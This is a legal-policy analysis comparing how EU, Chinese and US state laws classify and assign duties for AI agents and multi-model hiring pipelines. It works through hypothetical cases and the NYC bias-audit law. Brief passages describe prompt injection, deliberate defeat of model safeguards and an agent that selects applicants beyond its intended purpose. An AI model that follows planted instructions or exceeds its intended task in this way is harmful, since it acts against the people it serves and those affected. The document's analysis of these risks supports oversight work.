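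The Yuyao court's test is useful because it is based on control rather than ownership of the weights. It also separates the developers from the model, which the judge described as a general tool with built-in filters that was not itself criminal. But the defendants in both cases broke a model's safeguards deliberately and for profit, so the cases offer little guidance on developers like the founders, who leave the safeguards in place and might only be careless about permissions. The cases also don't settle who is responsible if a customer, rather than the developer, writes the instructions that defeat the safeguards.

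### Regulating the coordinating layer or the model

Hacker and Holweg argue that agents require a "fundamental shift" in oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents. This layer divides a job into smaller tasks and assigns each one to an agent. It also passes files between agents, has one agent check another's work, pauses for human approval and detects when an agent is stuck in a loop. They attribute much of the danger to an agent's privileges, such as the ability to make payments or interfere with a power grid. A model has no such privileges until someone connects it to other systems.

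They would regulate agents as AI systems with duties of their own. They also propose changes to contract law, including a "traffic light" scheme that would require more authorisation for riskier tasks and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody could delegate to an agent.

The Chinese cases support part of this argument, since changes outside the model were enough to defeat its safeguards. Likewise, in Case A, the founders, not the model company, control the agent's permissions.

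One argument for concentrating duties on model companies, which Hacker and Holweg accept, is that systemic risks come from the model and spread to every product built on it, so addressing them once in the model is cheaper and more effective. Gardhouse and colleagues, who also favour handling some risks in the model, note that software suppliers in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who had little practical control. Moving duties from model companies to two-person firms could repeat that mistake.

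The coordinating layer may also depend on a model. Hacker and Holweg note that language models can divide up tasks and assign them to agents. If a model decides when to pause for approval, how reliably it does so depends partly on training that the founders cannot inspect or change.

These arguments show that model companies control a large share of the risk, but "most" is too strong for harms that depend on what the agent can access. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them takes harmful actions. The developer can train the model to ignore such instructions, but no training is certain to work every time. The founders can stop the agent from sending out private data after it has read an untrusted page, which limits the damage if the training fails.

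Tech Policy Press's *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* criticises the Act for imposing only general cybersecurity requirements on agent providers. These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The Act names familiar attacks such as corrupting training data, but not prompt injection, which has already affected Google's Antigravity platform.

Hacker and Holweg do not propose removing model companies' duties, which under the Act apply alongside those of the system's provider. The case for adding new duties is stronger for the coordinating layer than for the model companies. Developers of the most capable models already have to evaluate those models for serious risks, while the founders have almost no duties concerning their agent's permissions. A modest rule could require the founders to limit the agent's access by default, keep a log and provide a way to stop the agent.

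Such a rule would work only if a company controlled the coordination. Agents from different firms can already exchange instructions through shared protocols, with each firm controlling only its own agent.

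## Classification by intended purpose, and chains of several models

Article 6 of the AI Act determines which systems are high-risk and therefore subject to the Act's main safety duties. A system can qualify as high-risk through EU product-safety law or through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Both routes depend largely on the purpose for which the provider offers the system.

The most detailed official reading of Article 6 is the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft predates the 2026 amendments to the Act, which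 changed one of the definitions the draft interprets.

### Regulated products

Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body.

Under the amended Article 3(14), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, something is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's guide, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, notes that the second condition can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. The amendments narrowed the first condition. Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes systems that serve only functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience.

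EU legislators also removed most machinery from the Act's direct scope by moving the machinery regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The high-risk duties do not apply directly to Section B products, and the product laws are supposed to adopt equivalent requirements later. An agent that controls an industrial robot therefore falls mainly under machinery law, even if its failure could injure a worker.

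Neither the founders' office agent in Case A nor the recruitment pipeline in Case C is part of a regulated product, so their status depends on Annex III.

### The listed uses in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk under the annex only if it is intended for one of the specific uses in the exhaustive list under these headings, so operating in one of the areas is not enough.

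Under employment, for example, the annex lists recruitment and selection, decisions on promotion and dismissal, and performance monitoring. The European Commission considers a tool high-risk if it ranks applicants for an employer. A tool that helps an applicant adapt a CV to a vacancy is outside the list, because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees its advice. An assistant that explains company policies to new staff is also outside the list.

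Providers must classify a system before they release it, whether or not anyone later uses it for the listed purpose. Human review makes no difference at this stage. A system for ranking applicants is on the list even if a recruiter makes every final decision, because its purpose is still to rank applicants.

### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that is on the list if the system is intended for at least one of these tasks:

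- A narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents or sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- Improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as flagging contradictions in a finished decision.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
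- A preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that an official will need when assessing a claim for benefits.

These systems are exempt on the grounds that they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission wants the four conditions for exemption read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. In its visa example, software that files documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" cannot. An output counts as preparatory if it gives the official general information, but not if it recommends an outcome in the case at hand.

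Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They have to document their reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments kept the registration but reduced the information that providers must enter. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the documented assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk rules.

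A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions from the groups. The people profiled need not be the ones the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions could qualify under the third condition, but it loses the exemption because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

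Profiling removes the exemption only for systems already on the high-risk list, so software that profiles shoppers to recommend shoes is not high-risk.

### Splitting a decision among components

Because the exemption depends on a system's task, a provider might try to divide one decision into several small tasks. Suppose an authority wants help with claims for a benefit that has an income limit. One component copies the claimant's income from a payslip, another looks up the household's limit, and a third compares the two numbers and marks the file. The provider could describe the first and third as narrow procedural tasks and the second as preparatory. But once the file is marked "over the limit", the official has little left to decide.

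The European Commission's draft treats AI systems that form part of a larger one as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". A component that could be exempt on its own loses the exemption if the whole system influences key aspects of the decision. It keeps the exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output neither structures nor feeds into the examination of an individual case. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, called this one of the more practically relevant clarifications in the draft.

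The Commission extends the rule to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. An agent that gathers applications, calls a document reader, compares candidates and emails a shortlist to a manager is therefore one system, even though each tool call looks harmless in the log.

The draft is less clear about components of agents that have no high-risk purpose. A later paragraph denies the exemption to any system that "is part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read alone, this would deny the exemption to an interview scheduler just because an agent calls it. But the paragraph refers back to the general rule, which includes the condition about purpose, so the narrower reading, which keeps that condition, is better.

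That condition also limits the rule. The Commission would exempt a scheduling tool that proposes interview times according to people's calendars. Suppose a scheduling agent has 40 applicants and only 20 free slots, and offers them to the applicants whose CVs look strongest. It has selected candidates through a series of linked actions, but its provider never intended it to. Under the Commission's test, it might still not be a high-risk system, even though software rejected 20 applicants. A regulator would have a stronger case for classifying it as high-risk if the provider had instructed the agent to resolve such conflicts as it saw fit.

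### Case C under Article 6

The recruitment pipeline in Case C ranks job applicants, which is almost exactly what one of the examples in the European Commission's draft does. The tool in that example compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores or a list such as "top 5 candidates". Recruiters may override it, but the scores are a primary input to their decisions, so the tool is high-risk. The pipeline's builder can't use the exemption, because ranking is neither procedural nor preparatory, and it profiles applicants by using their personal data to evaluate how well they would do a job.

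The builder might still argue that only part of the pipeline ranks anyone. Suppose the four models divide the work as follows.

| Model's task | If sold separately for recruitment | In the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Put each CV into standard fields | Exempt, if it only organises information for recruiters to search | Part of one high-risk system |
| Check professional licences against official registers | Exempt: it confirms or fails to confirm a fact | Part of the same system if the result affects the ranking |
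| Compare experience with the job description | High-risk: it assesses suitability | Part of the same system |
| Put the applicants in order | High-risk | Part of the same system |

Here the rule on combinations adds little, because the third and fourth models would trigger high-risk duties anyway. It matters more if the builder removes every judgement from the models. One model could extract years of experience, another the level of each degree, the third any gaps between jobs, and the last the distance from home to the office. A formula that people wrote by hand would then turn these facts into a score. Each model would seem only to describe the applicant, and under recital 12 the formula is not an AI system. Without the rule on combinations, applicants would be ranked, but no component would carry high-risk duties.

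Under the draft, the pipeline is high-risk because the joint outputs of the four models materially influence a decision about each applicant. The builder's one remaining argument is that the Commission's rule concerns AI systems that form "a more complex AI system", while the last and decisive step in this design is ordinary arithmetic. That argument should fail, since almost every AI system contains ordinary code and the draft is explicitly meant to stop builders from designing around the rules. But Article 6 itself has no provision on combined systems, and a court would not have to follow the Commission.

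A pipeline split among companies is harder to deal with. Four suppliers might each sell a general document-processing model without mentioning recruitment, and an employer might connect the models into a recruitment system. The employer is the provider of that high-risk system if it puts the system into service under its own name. The suppliers don't have a high-risk provider's duties. This is reasonable if the employer knows what it has built, but less so if a consultant or a coding agent quickly connected the models. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes between companies.

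Under Article 6, the result does not depend on the models' size or combined training compute, so four tiny models doing the same job would also be high-risk. The draft also counts the pipeline as one system for the purpose of classification, whereas the OECD's definition leaves open whether it is one system or several.

### Case A, whose makers name no high-risk use

The founders in Case A sell their agent for general office and coding work. Their materials don't mention recruitment, credit or schools, but a customer could ask the agent to shortlist applicants, assess a borrower or mark exams. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), companies regularly ask whether this possibility automatically makes multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot high-risk.

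They are not automatically high-risk, but under the draft they can become so if the provider does not rule out high-risk uses. The European Commission looks at everything a provider publishes about a system, including its instructions, contracts, usage policy and advertising. If these present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission deems its purpose to include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities. "General office work" foreseeably includes sorting CVs, and the founders named no purpose narrow enough to exclude that, so on this reading their agent is high-risk.

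The founders could avoid this by excluding the listed uses, but the limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent in all the materials. A line in the terms of service would not be enough if their examples or marketing suggested those uses, for instance with a video of the agent picking the best five CVs. The passage covers only how the founders present the agent. It does not require them to make the agent refuse to rank applicants, or to check whether customers respect the exclusion.

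The Act may not support this approach. It takes the intended purpose from the provider's own materials, and a firm that never thought about recruitment has not specified that use in them. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose, whereas the Commission's test counts some uses as intended because they are foreseeable. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission writes that a system whose purpose does not include a listed use "cannot be classified as high-risk" under Annex III, and that software for evaluating business tenders is not high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed person. The best defence of the approach is that a provider who advertises an agent for any task intends it for any task. This argument is convincing for a product sold as a universal assistant, but weaker for one sold mainly to programmers.

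If an accounting firm uses the agent to rank applicants, the founders' wording also helps determine whether they or the firm must meet the duties of the provider of a high-risk system. If the founders properly exclude such uses, those duties may pass to the firm, and the founders may not even have to share their documentation. Two identical agents could therefore fall into different classes because one company worded its exclusions more carefully.

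### When the high-risk duties start

These consequences are some way off. Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, took effect on 27 July, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), days before the first deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates in Article 113:

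| Route to high-risk status | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Article 6(2) and Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Article 6(1) and Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A main reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. A provider that follows the official standards can presume that its system complies with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others that month.

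The builder of the pipeline in Case C therefore has until December 2027 to comply. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption may not last long for an agent, since replacing its language model could well be a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

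### Why an agent that can attack networks may not be high-risk

Suppose a security company sells an agent that breaks into computer networks. Clients use it to attack their own systems and find weaknesses. The agent scans a network, finds a flaw, writes code to exploit it and moves from one machine to the next. Someone who stole a copy could use it to attack other people's networks.

No entry in Annex III describes this agent. The nearest area is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in the operation of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Selling the agent to a power company would not bring it within the list, because the European Commission's draft counts only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity, citing recital 55. Its examples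 of excluded systems are defensive, such as a decoy that attracts hackers and neutralises their attacks, but the same reasoning covers a tool for testing defences. The draft also limits this category to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical.

The law-enforcement area also does not specifically list software that police use to break into a suspect's computer. Its entries concern matters such as assessing people's risk of offending, evaluating evidence and profiling suspects. The Act does not apply at all to an agent used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

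Classifying systems by intended purpose can produce results that look odd when compared. The Commission classifies a translation tool as high-risk if transport staff need it to communicate with drivers, because a misunderstanding could cause an accident. It also classifies a fire-alarm controller in a cloud-computing centre as high-risk. An agent that could shut down the same centre from another country is not high-risk unless its provider intends it for a listed use.

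This is because Annex III classifies systems by where and for what purpose people will use them, not by how much damage they could do. The possibility of misuse cannot put a system on the list, but once a system is high-risk, its provider's risk assessment has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the founders' agent in Case A became high-risk, it would be because someone might use it to choose employees, even if its ability to attack networks were the greater danger.

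If the agent's language model has systemic risk, the model's developer still has to assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks. But this duty does not require the company selling the agent to check who its customers are, limit which networks the agent can reach, or provide a way to stop it.

The draft may also read the infrastructure entry too narrowly. Article 3(14) includes components whose failure would endanger people, but the Commission lists only protective functions as qualifying and excludes systems that merely optimise cost or efficiency. An agent that reroutes electricity to save money would probably fall outside the entry on that reading, even if a mistake could leave a hospital without power.

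### Arguments about classifying by purpose

One argument for the Act's approach is that it keeps regulation proportionate to the harm a use can cause. The same language model can write a birthday invitation or rank job applicants, and only the ranking can deprive someone of a livelihood. The European Commission says a limited list keeps unnecessary burdens off most systems, even within the eight areas. Capability is also a poor guide to harm in decisions about people. A lender can deny someone a mortgage because of a credit score based on a few variables, and a test for advanced abilities would not cover that scoring system.

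Classification by intended purpose also provides legal certainty. A company can compare its product with an exhaustive list before release, and the answer should be the same in every member state. Knowing the purpose makes testing possible too. The pipeline's builder can measure whether its rankings disadvantage women or people with disabilities, whereas nobody can test an agent for every task a customer might invent. Classification by capability would be less predictable, because an agent's abilities can change when someone improves its scaffold or replaces its model.

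These arguments are persuasive for products like Case C, where one company builds a system for one kind of decision, but weaker for general agents, whose users choose the purpose with each request. The Commission treats an open-ended purpose as including every foreseeable high-risk use. This protects people from providers who avoid considering such uses, but it may also impose duties designed for recruitment or credit scoring on a two-person firm whose customers use its agent only to fix software.

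Critics can also object that the provider both describes the purpose and judges whether an exemption applies. Horion says this approach "combines flexibility with accountability" and makes these decisions more consequential for providers, who need to be able to justify them. That accountability depends on an authority examining the file. The Commission also accepts that a system that meets one of the four conditions may be exempt "despite the fact that certain risks might remain", because there is no separate test of whether it is dangerous.

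The most serious objection is that a list of uses misses any danger not tied to one of them. The Commission reviews Annex III every year, but Article 7(1) lets it add uses only within the existing eight areas. It could therefore add a new use in recruitment, whereas a category for agents that attack computers would probably need new legislation.

Such legislation could leave the list in place. Like the Act's new ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent, it could depend on more than the provider's stated purpose. A rule for agents could depend on what they can access and do, such as whether they can run code on other people's machines. Its threshold would be harder to define than "recruitment", and some harmless coding tools would meet it. But the duties could be much lighter than those for high-risk systems, and they would apply to the security company's agent regardless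 of the purpose stated in its brochure.

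## US state laws on automated decisions

The United States has no general federal statute on AI, so many of its rules on AI in hiring, lending and housing come from the states. California, Colorado and Texas have each adopted a version of the OECD's definition of an AI system. Colorado's act and California's privacy regulations add a test of how much a system contributes to a decision about a person. These two tests depend more on a system's role when an employer or a bank uses it than on the provider's stated purpose, which matters more in the EU's high-risk classification.

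### Three versions of the OECD definition

California's AB 2885, passed in 2024, put one definition of "artificial intelligence" into several of the state's legal codes. The wording comes from the OECD, "with minor changes", according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which became law in June 2025, use a different version, which is worded identically in both. The California column follows the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024).

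| Element | OECD, 2023 | California | Colorado (2024) and Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | "an engineered or machine-based system" | "any machine-based system" |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Same | Same |
| Inference | It "infers" how to generate outputs | It "can" infer this | It "infers" this |
| Examples of outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | None | The same four |
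| Environment | Outputs can influence it | Same | Same |
| Autonomy | Systems vary | A system "varies in its level of autonomy" | Dropped |
| Adaptiveness | Systems vary | Dropped | Dropped |

These edits change little because the dropped wording set no conditions that a system had to meet. California's wording describes a single system whose autonomy varies, which is the reading the OECD tried to prevent in 2023. Taken literally, it would exclude a program whose degree of autonomy never changes, but a court would probably reject that reading.

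None of the three states copied the EU recital that excludes systems based on rules written solely by people, so a court would have to decide from the word "infers" alone whether a hand-written scoring program counts as AI.

All three versions cover the agent in Case A and the recruitment pipeline in Case C. California's AB 2885 attaches no duties to its definition, so being covered has no effect there unless another California law attaches duties to it.

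The Texas act bans certain uses of systems that meet its definition of AI, with no test of how much a system contributes to a decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists the bans as in force since 1 January 2026. Most of them depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Fines reach $200,000 for a violation that the offender cannot put right, but the attorney general must first give notice and wait 60 days.

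### How Colorado replaced its act

Colorado's 2024 act applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite "reservations", and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). One amending bill would have stopped treating people as developers if they offered a system with open model weights, according to a Colorado General Assembly summary. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the legislature did postpone the start date from February to 30 June 2026.

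The 2024 duties never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the act on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement that followed the recommendations of a bipartisan committee. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told CBS News (2026) that the original "was pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time".

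The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is now the state's law on the subject, but it applies only to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a pending lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it further.

The new act drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. Developers must give deployers documentation and tell them about material updates, which can include changes to software, model parameters or default settings. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The deployer must also let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.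 Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

The legislature also removed the definition of an AI system. The act now covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. Because the technology does not have to infer anything, the act can cover a fixed list of keywords for scoring CVs, which recital 12 would probably exclude from the EU's AI Act. Texas still uses the definition that Colorado removed.

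### Federal attempts to override state laws

Colorado rewrote its act partly because of pressure from the federal government. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws with federal law among the concerns that led to the new act. The Justice Department had also challenged a diversity provision in the 2024 act, and Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the rewrite omits it.

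Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can lead to lawsuits and put federal funding at risk. In a signing statement filed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), the governor of Texas had already told state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law ever prevented the state from enforcing AI rules.

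### How much a system must contribute to a decision

Colorado's 2026 act defines a consequential decision as one that affects a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services, or the terms on which the person gets them. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the act omits legal services, which were on the 2024 list.

Software contributes to such decisions in many ways, from storing an application form to rejecting the applicant. The 2024 act set the threshold at a "substantial factor". An AI system's output met this threshold if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome, whether or not it actually did so.

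The 2026 act replaced this with "materially influence", which requires that the output be more than a trivial factor in the decision and that it affect the outcome. The act lists constraining, ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways an output can affect an outcome. This suggests that a ranking on which a recruiter relied is enough, without proof of what would have happened otherwise. An employer could still argue that the new wording is narrower and excludes cases where it would have rejected the applicant anyway. The attorney general may adopt rules with presumptions and examples, which could settle the point.

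California's privacy regulations set a much higher threshold. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the second phrase means that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a person's involvement to count, the reviewer must:

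- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

A manager who approves every result without reading it does not meet these conditions.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's earlier draft was closer to Colorado's approach. It covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision. The human resources association SHRM quotes the draft's example of a score that a reviewer uses "as a primary factor". The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the definition to concentrate on a higher-risk use, simplify compliance and move closer to other jurisdictions' laws. The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from the decisions it defines as significant. It may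 revisit both definitions.

The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted the term "artificial intelligence" at the same time. The draft recorded in AGORA as *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* had defined the term in nearly the same words as the OECD. StateScoop attributes the deletion to pressure from Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups. One commenter feared that companies would describe their algorithms as AI and claim to be exempt. The agency correctly disagreed, since the rules apply to any technology that replaces a human decision. The change from "facilitate" to "replace" removed far more systems from the rules than the deletion did.

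California and Colorado both describe a competent human reviewer, but for different purposes. In California, a business with such a reviewer is outside the rules on automated decisions. In Colorado, the technology is still covered, and the deployer must provide the reviewer, where commercially reasonable, to anyone who receives an unfavorable decision. Colorado's description is also stricter, because the reviewer must have training, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

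Under California's approach, businesses do not have to send notices about tools that only advise a careful human. This also gives them a reason to involve a person, which may prevent some bad decisions. However, the regulations do not account for how often the reviewer disagrees with the output. A trained recruiter with full authority could follow the tool's ranking every time and still appear to satisfy all three conditions.

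### Excluded technologies and chat tools

A definition based on computation could cover a pocket calculator, so the states list excluded technologies. Colorado's 2024 list included calculators, databases, firewalls, spell-checkers and spreadsheets, but it excluded them only if they did not make, and were not a substantial factor in, a consequential decision. The list added almost nothing, because a system that met this condition was not high-risk anyway.

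The 2026 act removes the condition for most of the listed technologies, so the exclusions now have a real effect but create some risk of evasion. Databases are excluded even if an employer uses one to sort applicants by years of experience and interviews only the top ten. Spreadsheets are excluded only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning or language models. California kept a condition that a listed technology is excluded only if it does not replace human decision-making. The agency wanted to prevent businesses from avoiding the rules by setting up ordinary software to make significant decisions.

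Colorado's definition of a consequential decision also excludes certain activities, such as routine scheduling, customer-service triage and narrow data processing. Scheduling is excluded only if it does not materially influence who is selected. The act would therefore cover an interview scheduler that favours the applicants with the strongest CVs, even though such an agent might not be high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

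Chat tools have a separate exception. Under the 2024 act, a tool that answered questions in natural language could qualify if its usage policy banned discriminatory or harmful content and, again, it was not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The 2026 act requires that nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the tool for use in a consequential decision, and that an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in one.

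A sentence in the terms of service is therefore not enough to qualify for the exception. The condition on intended use refers to "a person" rather than the developer, so an employer that sets up a chatbot to choose between applicants seems to lose the exception even if the chatbot's maker forbids this use. An agent that runs commands and edits files may not qualify, because the exception is for technology that provides information, makes recommendations or generates content.

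### Case C with and without a human who approves the ranking

An employer using the recruitment pipeline in Case C to choose whom to interview could let the pipeline send the invitations or have a recruiter approve the ranking first.

| Law | Nobody approves the ranking | A recruiter approves the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (replaced) | High-risk | High-risk: the ranking assists the decision and could alter it |
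| Colorado, 2026 | Covered | Covered if the ranking affects who is chosen |
| California privacy regulations | Covered | Not covered if the recruiter meets all three conditions |
| Texas | Banned only if someone intends to discriminate | The same |

In California the result depends on what the recruiter does. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 highest-ranked CVs before choosing ten, a human has considered those 20 applicants, but the pipeline's output alone has ruled out the other 380. On a strict reading, the employer has used the technology without human involvement for 95% of the applicants. The agency's statement does not cover this situation, although long lists of applicants are a main reason to buy such a tool.

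If the pipeline is covered, the employer must notify applicants before using it and give them information about its logic on request. Applicants can also opt out, with exceptions that include some hiring decisions. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only to businesses that are large enough, or handle enough personal data, to fall under the state's consumer privacy act. California's civil rights regulator has separate employment rules, which also cover discrimination through tools that merely facilitate a human decision. An employer that avoids the privacy rules by adding a recruiter can therefore still be liable for a biased ranking.

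Colorado's act also deals quite well with a pipeline whose builder has split up the decision. It covers a hand-written formula that ranks applicants on facts extracted by the four models, because the formula itself uses computation on personal data. Colorado therefore needs no equivalent of the Commission's rule on combined systems. The builder's best option might be to put the formula in a spreadsheet and claim the exclusion. The act does not make clear whether a spreadsheet "uses" language models if they supply its figures.

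The companies that supply the four models may have duties too. Under Colorado's 2026 act, anyone who develops a component that is designed or marketed for use in a covered system is a developer and must provide documentation. The act exempts a supplier if the builder integrates its component without the supplier's "actual knowledge", which gives makers of general document-reading models little reason to find out what their customers build. In the EU, such suppliers normally need only a written agreement with the builder.

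If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination in Colorado, the court must divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility. Contracts between them generally cannot shift that liability. In Texas, an applicant cannot sue under HB 149, and a biased result alone does not prove the intent that the act requires.

### Case A makes no consequential decision

Colorado's act and California's privacy regulations do not apply to the founders' agent when it writes code or tidies a customer's files, however many tools it has, because it is not making decisions about anyone's job, home or loan. Even deleting a firm's accounts or emailing its client list to a stranger would not be a consequential decision, because neither action determines a person's access to one of the listed services. Texas's bans do not apply either, unless someone set out to cause one of the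 harms they cover.

If the accounting firm that bought the agent starts ranking job applicants with it, that use makes the firm the deployer of a covered technology in Colorado, regardless of the agent's intended purpose. The founders owe the firm documentation only if they marketed, configured, sold or licensed the agent for use in such decisions. Selling it for "general office work" probably does not meet that condition, whereas the European Commission's draft might treat such broad marketing as including recruitment.

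If a rejected applicant asks, the firm must disclose the system's name and version and the kinds of personal data the system used, but only as far as the developer has supplied the necessary information. If the founders have no duty to supply it, the firm may have little to tell the applicant.

Another California law, AB 316, addresses the harm that Case A is most likely to cause. It repeats the AB 2885 definition and prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It has no decision test. If a customer sued over deleted accounts, the founders could not argue in their defense that the agent deleted them autonomously, but the customer would still have to prove the rest of the claim. AB 316 does not require the founders to restrict the agent's access before harm occurs.

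California legislators have also considered a definition of "agentic AI". A State Assembly committee analysis describes a bill that would require the state's emergency services office to consider agents in a risk analysis. Amendments would add agents to an annual inventory of technology the state uses. Neither measure would place a duty on companies that sell agents.

### What happened under New York City's hiring law

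The best evidence of how a contribution test works in practice comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that the employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, and that penalties start at $500 for a first violation. No Texas city could adopt a similar law, because HB 149 overrides local rules on the use of AI.

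The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex category:

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The auditor decides many other details, which according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) include how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

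*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) quotes the law's broad definition of a tool, which covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. But the tool must also "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's narrow interpretation of that phrase, the tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

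In Case C, the employer therefore needs an audit if the pipeline sends the invitations itself, but not if a recruiter gives the ranking no more weight than, say, work experience. Only the employer knows how much weight the recruiter gives the ranking, and it does not have to publish its reasons for deciding that the law does not apply. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* calls this discretion "unfettered" and reports that employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months.

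In a more systematic study, *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 (under 5%) that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice to candidates.

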